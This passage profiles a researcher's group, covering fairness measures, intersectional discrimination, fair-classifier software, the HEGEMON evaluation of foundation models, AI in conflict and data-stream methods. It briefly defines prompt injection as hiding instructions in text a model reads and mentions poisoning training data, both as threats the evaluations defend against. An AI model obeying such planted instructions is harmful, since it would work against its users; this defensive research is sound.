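The chapter describes both sides of this dispute without taking one. Some researchers build a trade-off into the model by minimising the sum of a prediction error and a weighted penalty for unfairness. Others deny that there has to be a trade-off. Dutta and colleagues, for example, argue that it can arise because the data are less informative about one group, perhaps as a result of past discrimination. In a July 2025 lecture in Thessaloniki, *Bias & Fairness in AI Systems*, Ntoutsi leaned towards this view, suggesting that the trade-off "may be fixable with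 better, fairer data".

Making a model fairer usually lowers its accuracy on existing datasets, though often only slightly. In Mehta's experiments on the Adult data, the most effective method raised accuracy for the worst-off group from 71.2% to 79.3% and lowered average accuracy from 84.3% to 82.6%. Some of this loss may not be real. If loan officers used to reject creditworthy women and the data record those women as bad risks, a model that correctly accepts them is marked wrong.

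However, better data cannot always prevent fairness from reducing accuracy. In the example above, a perfectly accurate model would accept 60% of men and 30% of women. With equal numbers of each, statistical parity would require wrong decisions for at least 15% of all applicants. Equal opportunity, which compares only creditworthy applicants, would require none. Whether fairness reduces accuracy therefore depends partly on the definition used.

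### Fair to women, fair to older people, unfair to older women

Each of these examples involves only one protected attribute. Much of Ntoutsi's recent work is about multi-dimensional discrimination, which involves more than one, such as gender and age. She works on it mainly with Arjun Roy, the doctoral student from the BIAS project in Hannover. They and the legal scholar Jan Horstmann compared how the law and machine learning handle the problem.

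Roy, Horstmann and Ntoutsi (2023), in *Multi-dimensional discrimination in Law and Machine Learning*, illustrate it with police suspects, grouped by gender and race. The same arithmetic works for 100 loan applicants grouped by gender and age:

| | Applicants | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 40 | 10 |
| Older men | 20 | 20 |
| Younger women | 20 | 20 |
| Older women | 20 | 0 |

The bank accepts half of each gender (30 of 60 men and 20 of 40 women) and half of each age group (30 of 60 younger people and 20 of 40 older people). It is fair by gender and by age when each is considered separately, even though it rejects every older woman.

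The obvious remedy is to compare the four subgroups, but researchers disagree about how. One measure multiplies a subgroup's share of the population by the absolute difference between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. For the older women this is 0.2 × |0 − 0.5| = 0.1. If they were only 2% of applicants, it would be 0.01, and a bank could reject all of them and still pass at a tolerance of 0.05. Another measure compares the lowest and highest acceptance rates, regardless of subgroup size. This bank would fail, but in a very small subgroup a low rate may be due to chance.

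Small subgroups are also hard for a model to learn from, and combining attributes creates more of them. Three yes-or-no attributes make eight subgroups, and ten make 1,024. In the Adult data, Roy and colleagues counted 22,856 older white men but only 555 young Black women, of whom nine had high incomes.

EU anti-discrimination law has a different difficulty, because it lists grounds such as sex, age and ethnic origin separately. This can work for what Roy and colleagues call cumulative discrimination, where separate disadvantages add up. A minimum height for security jobs, for instance, disadvantages women and people of some nationalities, and women of those nationalities most. A court can examine each ground in turn and find a disadvantage. In intersectional discrimination the grounds are inseparable, as when a ban on headscarves affects Muslim women in particular. The older women at the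 bank have the same problem, since the bank could defend itself by showing that its figures are equal across genders and across age groups. The European Court of Justice has mostly avoided the issue and once resisted recognising intersectional discrimination as a special type. Spain passed a law in 2022 that covers it explicitly.

Their third type, sequential discrimination, happens over several steps. For example, a company might move 80% of men and 50% of women past the CV stage, then treat the sexes equally in its tests. Under the measure Roy and colleagues adopt from earlier work, women would have to pass the final interview at about 2.2 times the men's rate for the discrimination score to reach zero, although 1.6 times would already give men and women the same overall chance. The measure deliberately penalises early discrimination more heavily. It is unclear whether a court would accept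 this as a remedy.

### Wealth and effort

EU law does not list socio-economic status as a protected ground, although ten of the 27 member states have related grounds in their own laws. In *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act* (2025), Roy, Papadopoulos, Stavroula Rizou and Ntoutsi argue that common fairness measures therefore miss an important source of disadvantage.

The Adult data they used contain no direct measure of wealth, so they classed the 5% of people with the highest capital gains as privileged and everyone else as underprivileged. One of their classifiers aimed to predict high incomes at equal rates for men and women within each occupation. It still predicted a high income for 86% of privileged women and 22% of other women. Much of that gap may reflect a real difference in income, because people with large capital gains tend to have high incomes.

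Their proposed measure is Socio-Economic Parity. In its simplest form it requires, for each protected group s,

|P(accepted) − P(accepted | underprivileged, s)| ≤ ε

Underprivileged women, for example, should be accepted at a rate within a permitted difference, ε, of the overall rate. The full version also rewards effort, using weekly working hours as a proxy. Underprivileged people who work long hours should do at least as well as those who work less, with more weight given to longer hours. The model should also not wrongly favour privileged people more often than hard-working underprivileged people. A stricter variant applies these requirements within each occupation.

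The simple form is weak when the privileged group is so small. If a model accepts 90% of the privileged 5% and 24% of everyone else, the overall rate is 27.3%. The measure shows a gap of only 3.3 points, although the two groups' acceptance rates differ by 66 points.

Roy and Papadopoulos tested the stricter variant. The share of hard-working underprivileged women with a high-income prediction rose from 35% to 56%, while the overall rates stayed fairly close (24% for women and 28% for men). But 47% of the hard-working underprivileged women who actually had low incomes now got a wrong high-income prediction. If a lender relied on such predictions, some of these women might get loans they couldn't repay.

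Working hours are also a doubtful measure of effort. For example, a woman who works part-time because she cares for a parent would count as making little effort. Roy and Papadopoulos say they chose hours only as an illustration and that other datasets still need testing.

They connect the measure to the AI Act, which classes most credit scoring as high-risk and requires providers to look for and reduce bias. The Act relies on existing law to define discrimination. Roy and Papadopoulos suggest using fairness measures as statistical evidence of indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Poverty is not a protected ground in EU law, so such a case would still have to rest on a ground like sex.

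### MAMMOth and MMM-Fair

This work was part of MAMMOth, an EU project on discrimination involving several attributes and types of data. The project ran from November 2022 to 31 October 2025 under the Centre for Research and Technology Hellas in Thessaloniki, where Papadopoulos and Rizou work. CORDIS's *Multi-Attribute, Multimodal Bias Mitigation in AI Systems* lists three areas of application: credit decisions, face-based online identity checks, and the visibility of researchers in academic search engines. The project also consulted groups such as migrants and people with disabilities about its research.

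Ntoutsi's group was the leading contributor to the MAMMOth project's work on reducing multi-dimensional bias, according to Universität der Bundeswehr München's *MAMMOth Project Concludes with UniBw Advancing Multidimensional Bias Mitigation in AI* (2025). The university says the project held more than 30 workshops and reached over 12,000 organisations, but it doesn't say how many of them use the project's tools.

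One of the group's tools is MMM-Fair, a free program for training fair classifiers. The three Ms stand for multi-objective, multi-attribute and multi-definition, according to its PyPI download page, *A multi-objective multi-fairness boosting classifier*. MMM-Fair trains classifiers much as AdaFair does. The user picks the protected attributes and a definition of fairness, and the program produces a range of models rather than just one.

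It then plots the best available compromises, known as the Pareto front. Suppose model A is 84% accurate with a fairness gap of 15 points, model B is 82% accurate with a gap of 5, and model C is 81% accurate with a gap of 8. C is worse than B on both counts, so it is left off the front. The user chooses between A and B. A language model can explain the results in a chat, but it does not calculate them.

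In *MMM-fair* (2025), Swati, Panagiotou, Roy and Ntoutsi say that the program uncovers intersectional bias and reduces disparities without sacrificing accuracy, but they give no figures for this. They acknowledge that it handles only data in tables, suits small to medium-sized analyses, and still needs usability studies.

It may also protect subgroups poorly. Its training appears to combine the unfairness found for each protected attribute separately. If so, the bank that rejects every older woman would get a perfect score, unless the user had entered gender and age combined as a single attribute. The program does chart subgroups before training, so a careful user might notice the problem.

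Swati and Panagiotou write that what is fair "should be the user's choice, not the algorithm's". But in their example, the user is a team at a financial institution, and loan applicants have no say in the choice. In her Thessaloniki lecture, Ntoutsi called for engaging with affected communities, which the software can't do for the institution.

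## What does her group at the Bundeswehr University Munich do?

The German armed forces run two universities, in Munich and Hamburg, mainly to give future officers an ordinary academic degree. Ntoutsi's chair in Munich belongs to the computer science department and to Research Institute CODE, whose researchers work on network and software security, privacy and disinformation. Bundeswehr University Munich reported that more than 500 people from universities, the armed forces, public authorities and companies attended CODE's 2025 annual conference.

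Open source intelligence, the field named in her job title, means collecting and analysing information that anyone can obtain, such as news reports, social media posts and commercial satellite images. An analyst might use photos posted online to work out when a bridge was destroyed. The term is unrelated to open-source software.

Ntoutsi's Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AIML) group lists robust, responsible and generative AI as its subjects. It lists applications in education, social networks, banking, agriculture, manufacturing and engineering, but not in intelligence work, so her title is a poor guide to what the group does. Its methods overlap somewhat with those of intelligence work, since public sources can be biased, out of date or deliberately false, and the group studies all three problems under robustness.

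In a 2022 interview with Universität der Bundeswehr München, Ntoutsi said she chose CODE because security specialists already use machine learning to monitor networks and detect attacks, and because their data are plentiful, fast-changing and not always reliable. Attackers can also target the models, for example by planting false examples in the training data. She wanted to build models that withstand this and expected to find security experts at CODE to work with. Munich's universities, technology companies and investors also attracted her. Her answers don't mention open source intelligence.

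### People and subjects

AIML's staff page lists one postdoctoral researcher and six doctoral students besides Ntoutsi. Two external doctoral students work at L3S in Hannover and at the Centre for Research and Technology Hellas in Greece. The university's news items up to 2025 name Swati Swati as a postdoc, and Arjun Roy, Emmanouil (Manolis) Panagiotou, Chethan Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Tobias Callies and Abheek Dhingra among the other researchers.

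Krishnamurthy Ramanaik's work follows up on the plan from the interview. Two of his papers with the group cover weaknesses in autoencoders (networks that compress data and then reconstruct it) and in models that combine images and language. Both are listed among the 2026 announcements beside Universität der Bundeswehr München's *Machines like us?* (2025). Panagiotou works on counterfactual explanations for tables that mix numbers and categories. The mix is awkward because a loan applicant's income can rise by any amount, while employment status can only switch between categories such as "employed" and "self-employed".

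The group's work on generative AI includes a 2025 paper on "jackets", the steel frames that hold offshore wind turbines on the seabed. Engineers have few records of such designs, and some types are rare, so the group generated artificial ones. Ntoutsi's first fairness paper took the same basic approach, adding artificial records of women with high incomes.

In 2024 Ntoutsi was a research track co-chair of the ECML PKDD conference, a role that involves overseeing the selection of its main papers. She and Philip Naumann had presented their work on counterfactuals there in 2021.

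### HEGEMON

The group's most direct work for the security services is its part in HEGEMON ("Holistic Evaluation of Generative Foundation Models in the Security Context"), a three-year research competition run by the Cyberagentur, a German federal agency that funds cybersecurity research. The teams test foundation models (large models trained on broad data and used for many tasks) and adapt them for work with maps and geographic information.

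Cyberagentur opened the competition in June 2025. In *HEGEMON researches evaluation and adaptation of generative foundation models for safety-critical applications*, the agency explained that German security authorities were interested in foundation models but had no comprehensive tests for their own purposes. Most models come from private companies in the United States and China, which often disclose little about the training data. The agency's example is a soldier who uses a model to summarise a long order, where a mistake matters far more than in an ordinary office.

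Cyberagentur's *Europe’s path to a more transparent application of foundation models* names the four contractors:

- the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), with the company GAF
- the AI company dida
- the Fraunhofer Institute for Integrated Circuits
- the Institute for Applied Computer Science (InfAI)

Ntoutsi's group and the university's Earth Observation group are on dida's team, according to dida's *HEGEMON*. Their project started in November 2025. The Cyberagentur funds the research in full, and the teams keep the right to exploit their results commercially.

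Every team has to build three applications. The first generates country reports on security topics. dida plans to fine-tune language models to combine dozens of sources into a summary that readers can trace back to those sources. This part of the group's work comes closest to open source intelligence.

The second turns aerial images into vector maps, which store roads and buildings as lines and outlines with coordinates rather than as pixels. dida's team also has to simplify detailed maps to the German standard for a scale of 1:50,000. At that scale a house 10 metres wide is 0.2 millimetres across, so the software must merge, enlarge or omit buildings. It must also preserve spatial relations, so that a house north of a road doesn't end up south of it. dida calls this a largely unsolved problem.

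The third is a chatbot that answers questions about a map, such as whether it shows any medical facilities and at what coordinates.

dida's team judges the models by five groups of criteria:

- **Technical performance:** how well a model does the task, and how robustly.
- **Security:** resistance to manipulation, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.
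- **Trustworthiness:** consistency, explainability, fairness, usability and compliance with rules.
- **Cost:** money, computing time and energy.
- **Strategy:** whether Germany can run and adapt the model without foreign infrastructure.

These criteria can favour different models. An American model that runs only on its developer's servers might write the best country reports but fail the strategic criteria, while a weaker model on the army's own computers would pass them. A ranking therefore depends on how much weight each group of criteria gets.

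Fairness is one item under trustworthiness, and dida doesn't define it. Ntoutsi's usual measures compare groups of people, such as male and female loan applicants, but a map chatbot makes no decisions about applicants. One could compare regions instead. If the chatbot finds 95% of clinics in cities but 60% of those in villages, relief workers who rely on it will overlook more villagers.

The teams also write the benchmarks (sets of test tasks, data and scoring rules), so each has a reason to write tests that suit its own model. The Cyberagentur therefore has the teams evaluate one another's solutions and try to break them. They submit their models and benchmarks to a separate platform, which runs everything under identical conditions and publishes the results on a leaderboard for the participants. This should expose a model that does well only on its own team's tests, but not a weakness that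 all four teams overlook.

The main tests come after 9, 20 and 36 months, and two of the three are still to come. In 2026 Universität der Bundeswehr München announced that the jury had ranked the group's consortium first in the first phase, and congratulated Panagiotou, Callies and Ntoutsi. The notice contains no scores, so it is hard to tell how large the lead was or how well the applications work.

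### AI in conflict

On 14 February 2025, Ntoutsi spoke about AI and the protection of civilians at a side event of the Munich Security Conference. She explained the technical risks, according to the ethics institute that co-hosted the panel (TUM IEAI, 2025). She said that AI decisions are hard to understand mainly because the algorithms are implicit, meaning that nobody writes out their rules. She also warned about outdated or AI-generated training data.

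She went further in *Panel* (2025), her own post about the event. Data from a war zone may be scarce or wrong, leave out one side, or contain deliberate disinformation. Sharing better data can also endanger the people it describes if an adversary gets hold of it. Even with good data, somebody has to decide what the system should optimise. In Ntoutsi's example, a disaster aid system that maximises delivery speed may favour cities, where the data is better, and neglect remote communities that need help most.

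Suppose a lorry can make ten deliveries a day in a city but only three in the mountains. A program that maximises total deliveries will send every lorry to the city, even with more accurate data on the roads. The relief agency would have to change the goal, for instance by guaranteeing each district a minimum number of deliveries. Ntoutsi makes the general point that models take shortcuts to their goal, and that optimisation alone does not rule out the undesirable ones.

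She considers the EU AI Act's principles for responsible AI necessary but not sufficient where there are many parties, conflicting aims and adversaries. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so much of this area falls outside its rules. Ntoutsi leaves open which tasks people should automate, even with human oversight. Her position is cautious, but it avoids the hardest question, whether a machine should ever select human targets. The post is about harm from bad data, badly chosen goals and misuse, and does not discuss AI escaping human control.

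Ntoutsi also co-authored *Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024), which covers how attackers can exploit these models. One such attack is prompt injection, which is among the threats in HEGEMON's security criteria.

### Rare events in a changing stream

The group still works on data streams, Ntoutsi's main subject at LMU. *Inference-Time Prior Adaptation for Imbalanced Data Streams under Concept Drift* (Callies, Ntoutsi and Zimek, 2026), a workshop paper at ECML PKDD, addresses streams in which one outcome is rare and its frequency changes. Fraudulent card payments are a typical case.

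Their method, PAI-KNN, is a form of k-nearest neighbours. In the experiments it kept the latest 1,024 records and compared each new one with the 20 most similar. In an ordinary vote among those 20, honest payments nearly always win because there are so many of them. PAI-KNN corrects for this with

score of a class = neighbours in that class / recent records in that class

Suppose 16 neighbours are honest and 4 are fraudulent, and the last 1,000 payments include 950 honest ones and 50 frauds. The scores are 16/950 ≈ 0.017 for honest and 4/50 = 0.08 for fraud, so the program flags the payment. If fraud later makes up half of the 1,000, the same neighbours give scores of 0.032 for honest and 0.008 for fraud, and the program lets the payment through. Users can weaken the correction if they care more about overall accuracy.

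PAI-KNN sets how far back "recent" goes by comparing the latest 64 labels with the 64 before them. If a statistical test finds no significant difference in the mix of classes, it doubles the period and tests again, up to the full 1,024 labels. It therefore uses a short period after a sudden change.

This creates a mismatch, because the neighbours still come from the whole memory. Suppose fraud jumps from 5% to half of the last 64 payments. The recent counts are now equal, so the correction disappears, but most of the stored payments are still old and honest. The program would let through a payment with 4 frauds among its 20 neighbours, although it would have flagged that payment using counts from the whole memory (80 frauds and 944 honest payments). It could miss frauds just as they become common, until newer payments fill the memory.

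The experiments used artificial streams of 200,000 records each. Callies and his co-authors mainly used the G-mean, which for two classes is the square root of the product of the shares of each class correctly recognised. A classifier that recognises 90% of honest payments and 40% of frauds scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, while one that misses every fraud scores 0. When the balance between the classes changed, PAI-KNN matched much more complex methods on this measure but had lower accuracy. It beat them under gradual concept drift with strong imbalance, and generally did worse when the data didn't change, because it forgets old records that are still useful.

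In the paper, Callies and colleagues also question a method that Ntoutsi published in 2020 with Amir Abolfazli, then her doctoral student. It adapts by sorting and removing stored records, which they argue can discard a supposed outlier that later proves to be typical. They could not compare it directly with their own method because the available versions of the older program struggled with such long streams, and they conclude that the two approaches complement each other.

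### Explaining what has changed

PAI-KNN adapts its predictions but doesn't show users what has changed. "Explaining Changes in Evolving Systems", another of the group's 2026 papers, addresses that problem. ICDM, a data mining conference, accepted it for its Blue Sky track, which is for research visions of up to four pages (ICDM, *Call for BlueSky Track Papers*). Mackoul (2026), in *Call for Papers*, lists the conference for 12–15 November 2026 in Shenyang, China.

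Ntoutsi had already written about the subject with Mykola Pechenizkiy and Jerzy Stefanowski in an unpublished manuscript from 2024–25, "The goals and means of XAI [explainable AI] in ML over evolving data". The ICDM paper may well have grown out of it. In *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals*, Stępka and Stefanowski (2025) credit the manuscript with the idea that one should describe a change at the levels of the data, the model and the explanation.

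They tested this on artificial data. In one case, two groups of records swapped labels while the records themselves stayed the same. In terms of loans, imagine a bank that used to lend to people with high incomes and now lends to people with low debts. Applicants with low incomes and low debts used to be rejected and are now accepted, and those with high incomes and high debts have gone the other way. With the paper's figures, on a scale from 0 to 1, the three levels look like this:

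| Level | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Average applicant in each class, before and after | Among accepted applicants, average income falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and average debt from 0.5 to 0.2 |
| Model | Predictions of the old and the retrained model | They disagree on about half of all applicants, and on everyone in the two swapped groups |
| Explanation | The change that would reverse the decision for each group | The two groups have changed places, and the advice is very different: "earn more" has become "owe less" |

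The averages alone aren't enough to tell whether the bank changed its policy or different people started applying. The disagreement between the models shows where the change happened, and the counterfactual explanations show what it means for applicants. Stępka and Stefanowski conclude that only the explanations establish that the labels were swapped, which seems too strong. Comparing all applicants, regardless of class, would have shown that the population hadn't changed, and the models' total disagreement on two groups would then have pointed to new labels.

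Their case of a vanished group is more convincing. The old and new models made almost the same predictions on the available data, so comparing them at the model level revealed no change. The class averages changed but didn't show why. Only the group explanations identified the missing group, much as MONIC would have done by comparing clusters.

The method also shares a weakness with MONIC, in that the groups can change when the data have not. Stępka and Stefanowski found that different random starting points produced very different counterfactuals and groups, so they switched to a more stable way of generating them. Their artificial groups were also neatly separated, but real customers rarely fall into such distinct groups.

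It is also unclear how to evaluate such an explanation. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, points out that existing measures assess an explanation at a single moment, not how it changes over time. He also wants more tests with people, since most papers on explainable AI claim that explanations serve users but do not check this with a user study. The bank could run a simple test of this kind by having loan officers read the explanation and then asking them what changed.
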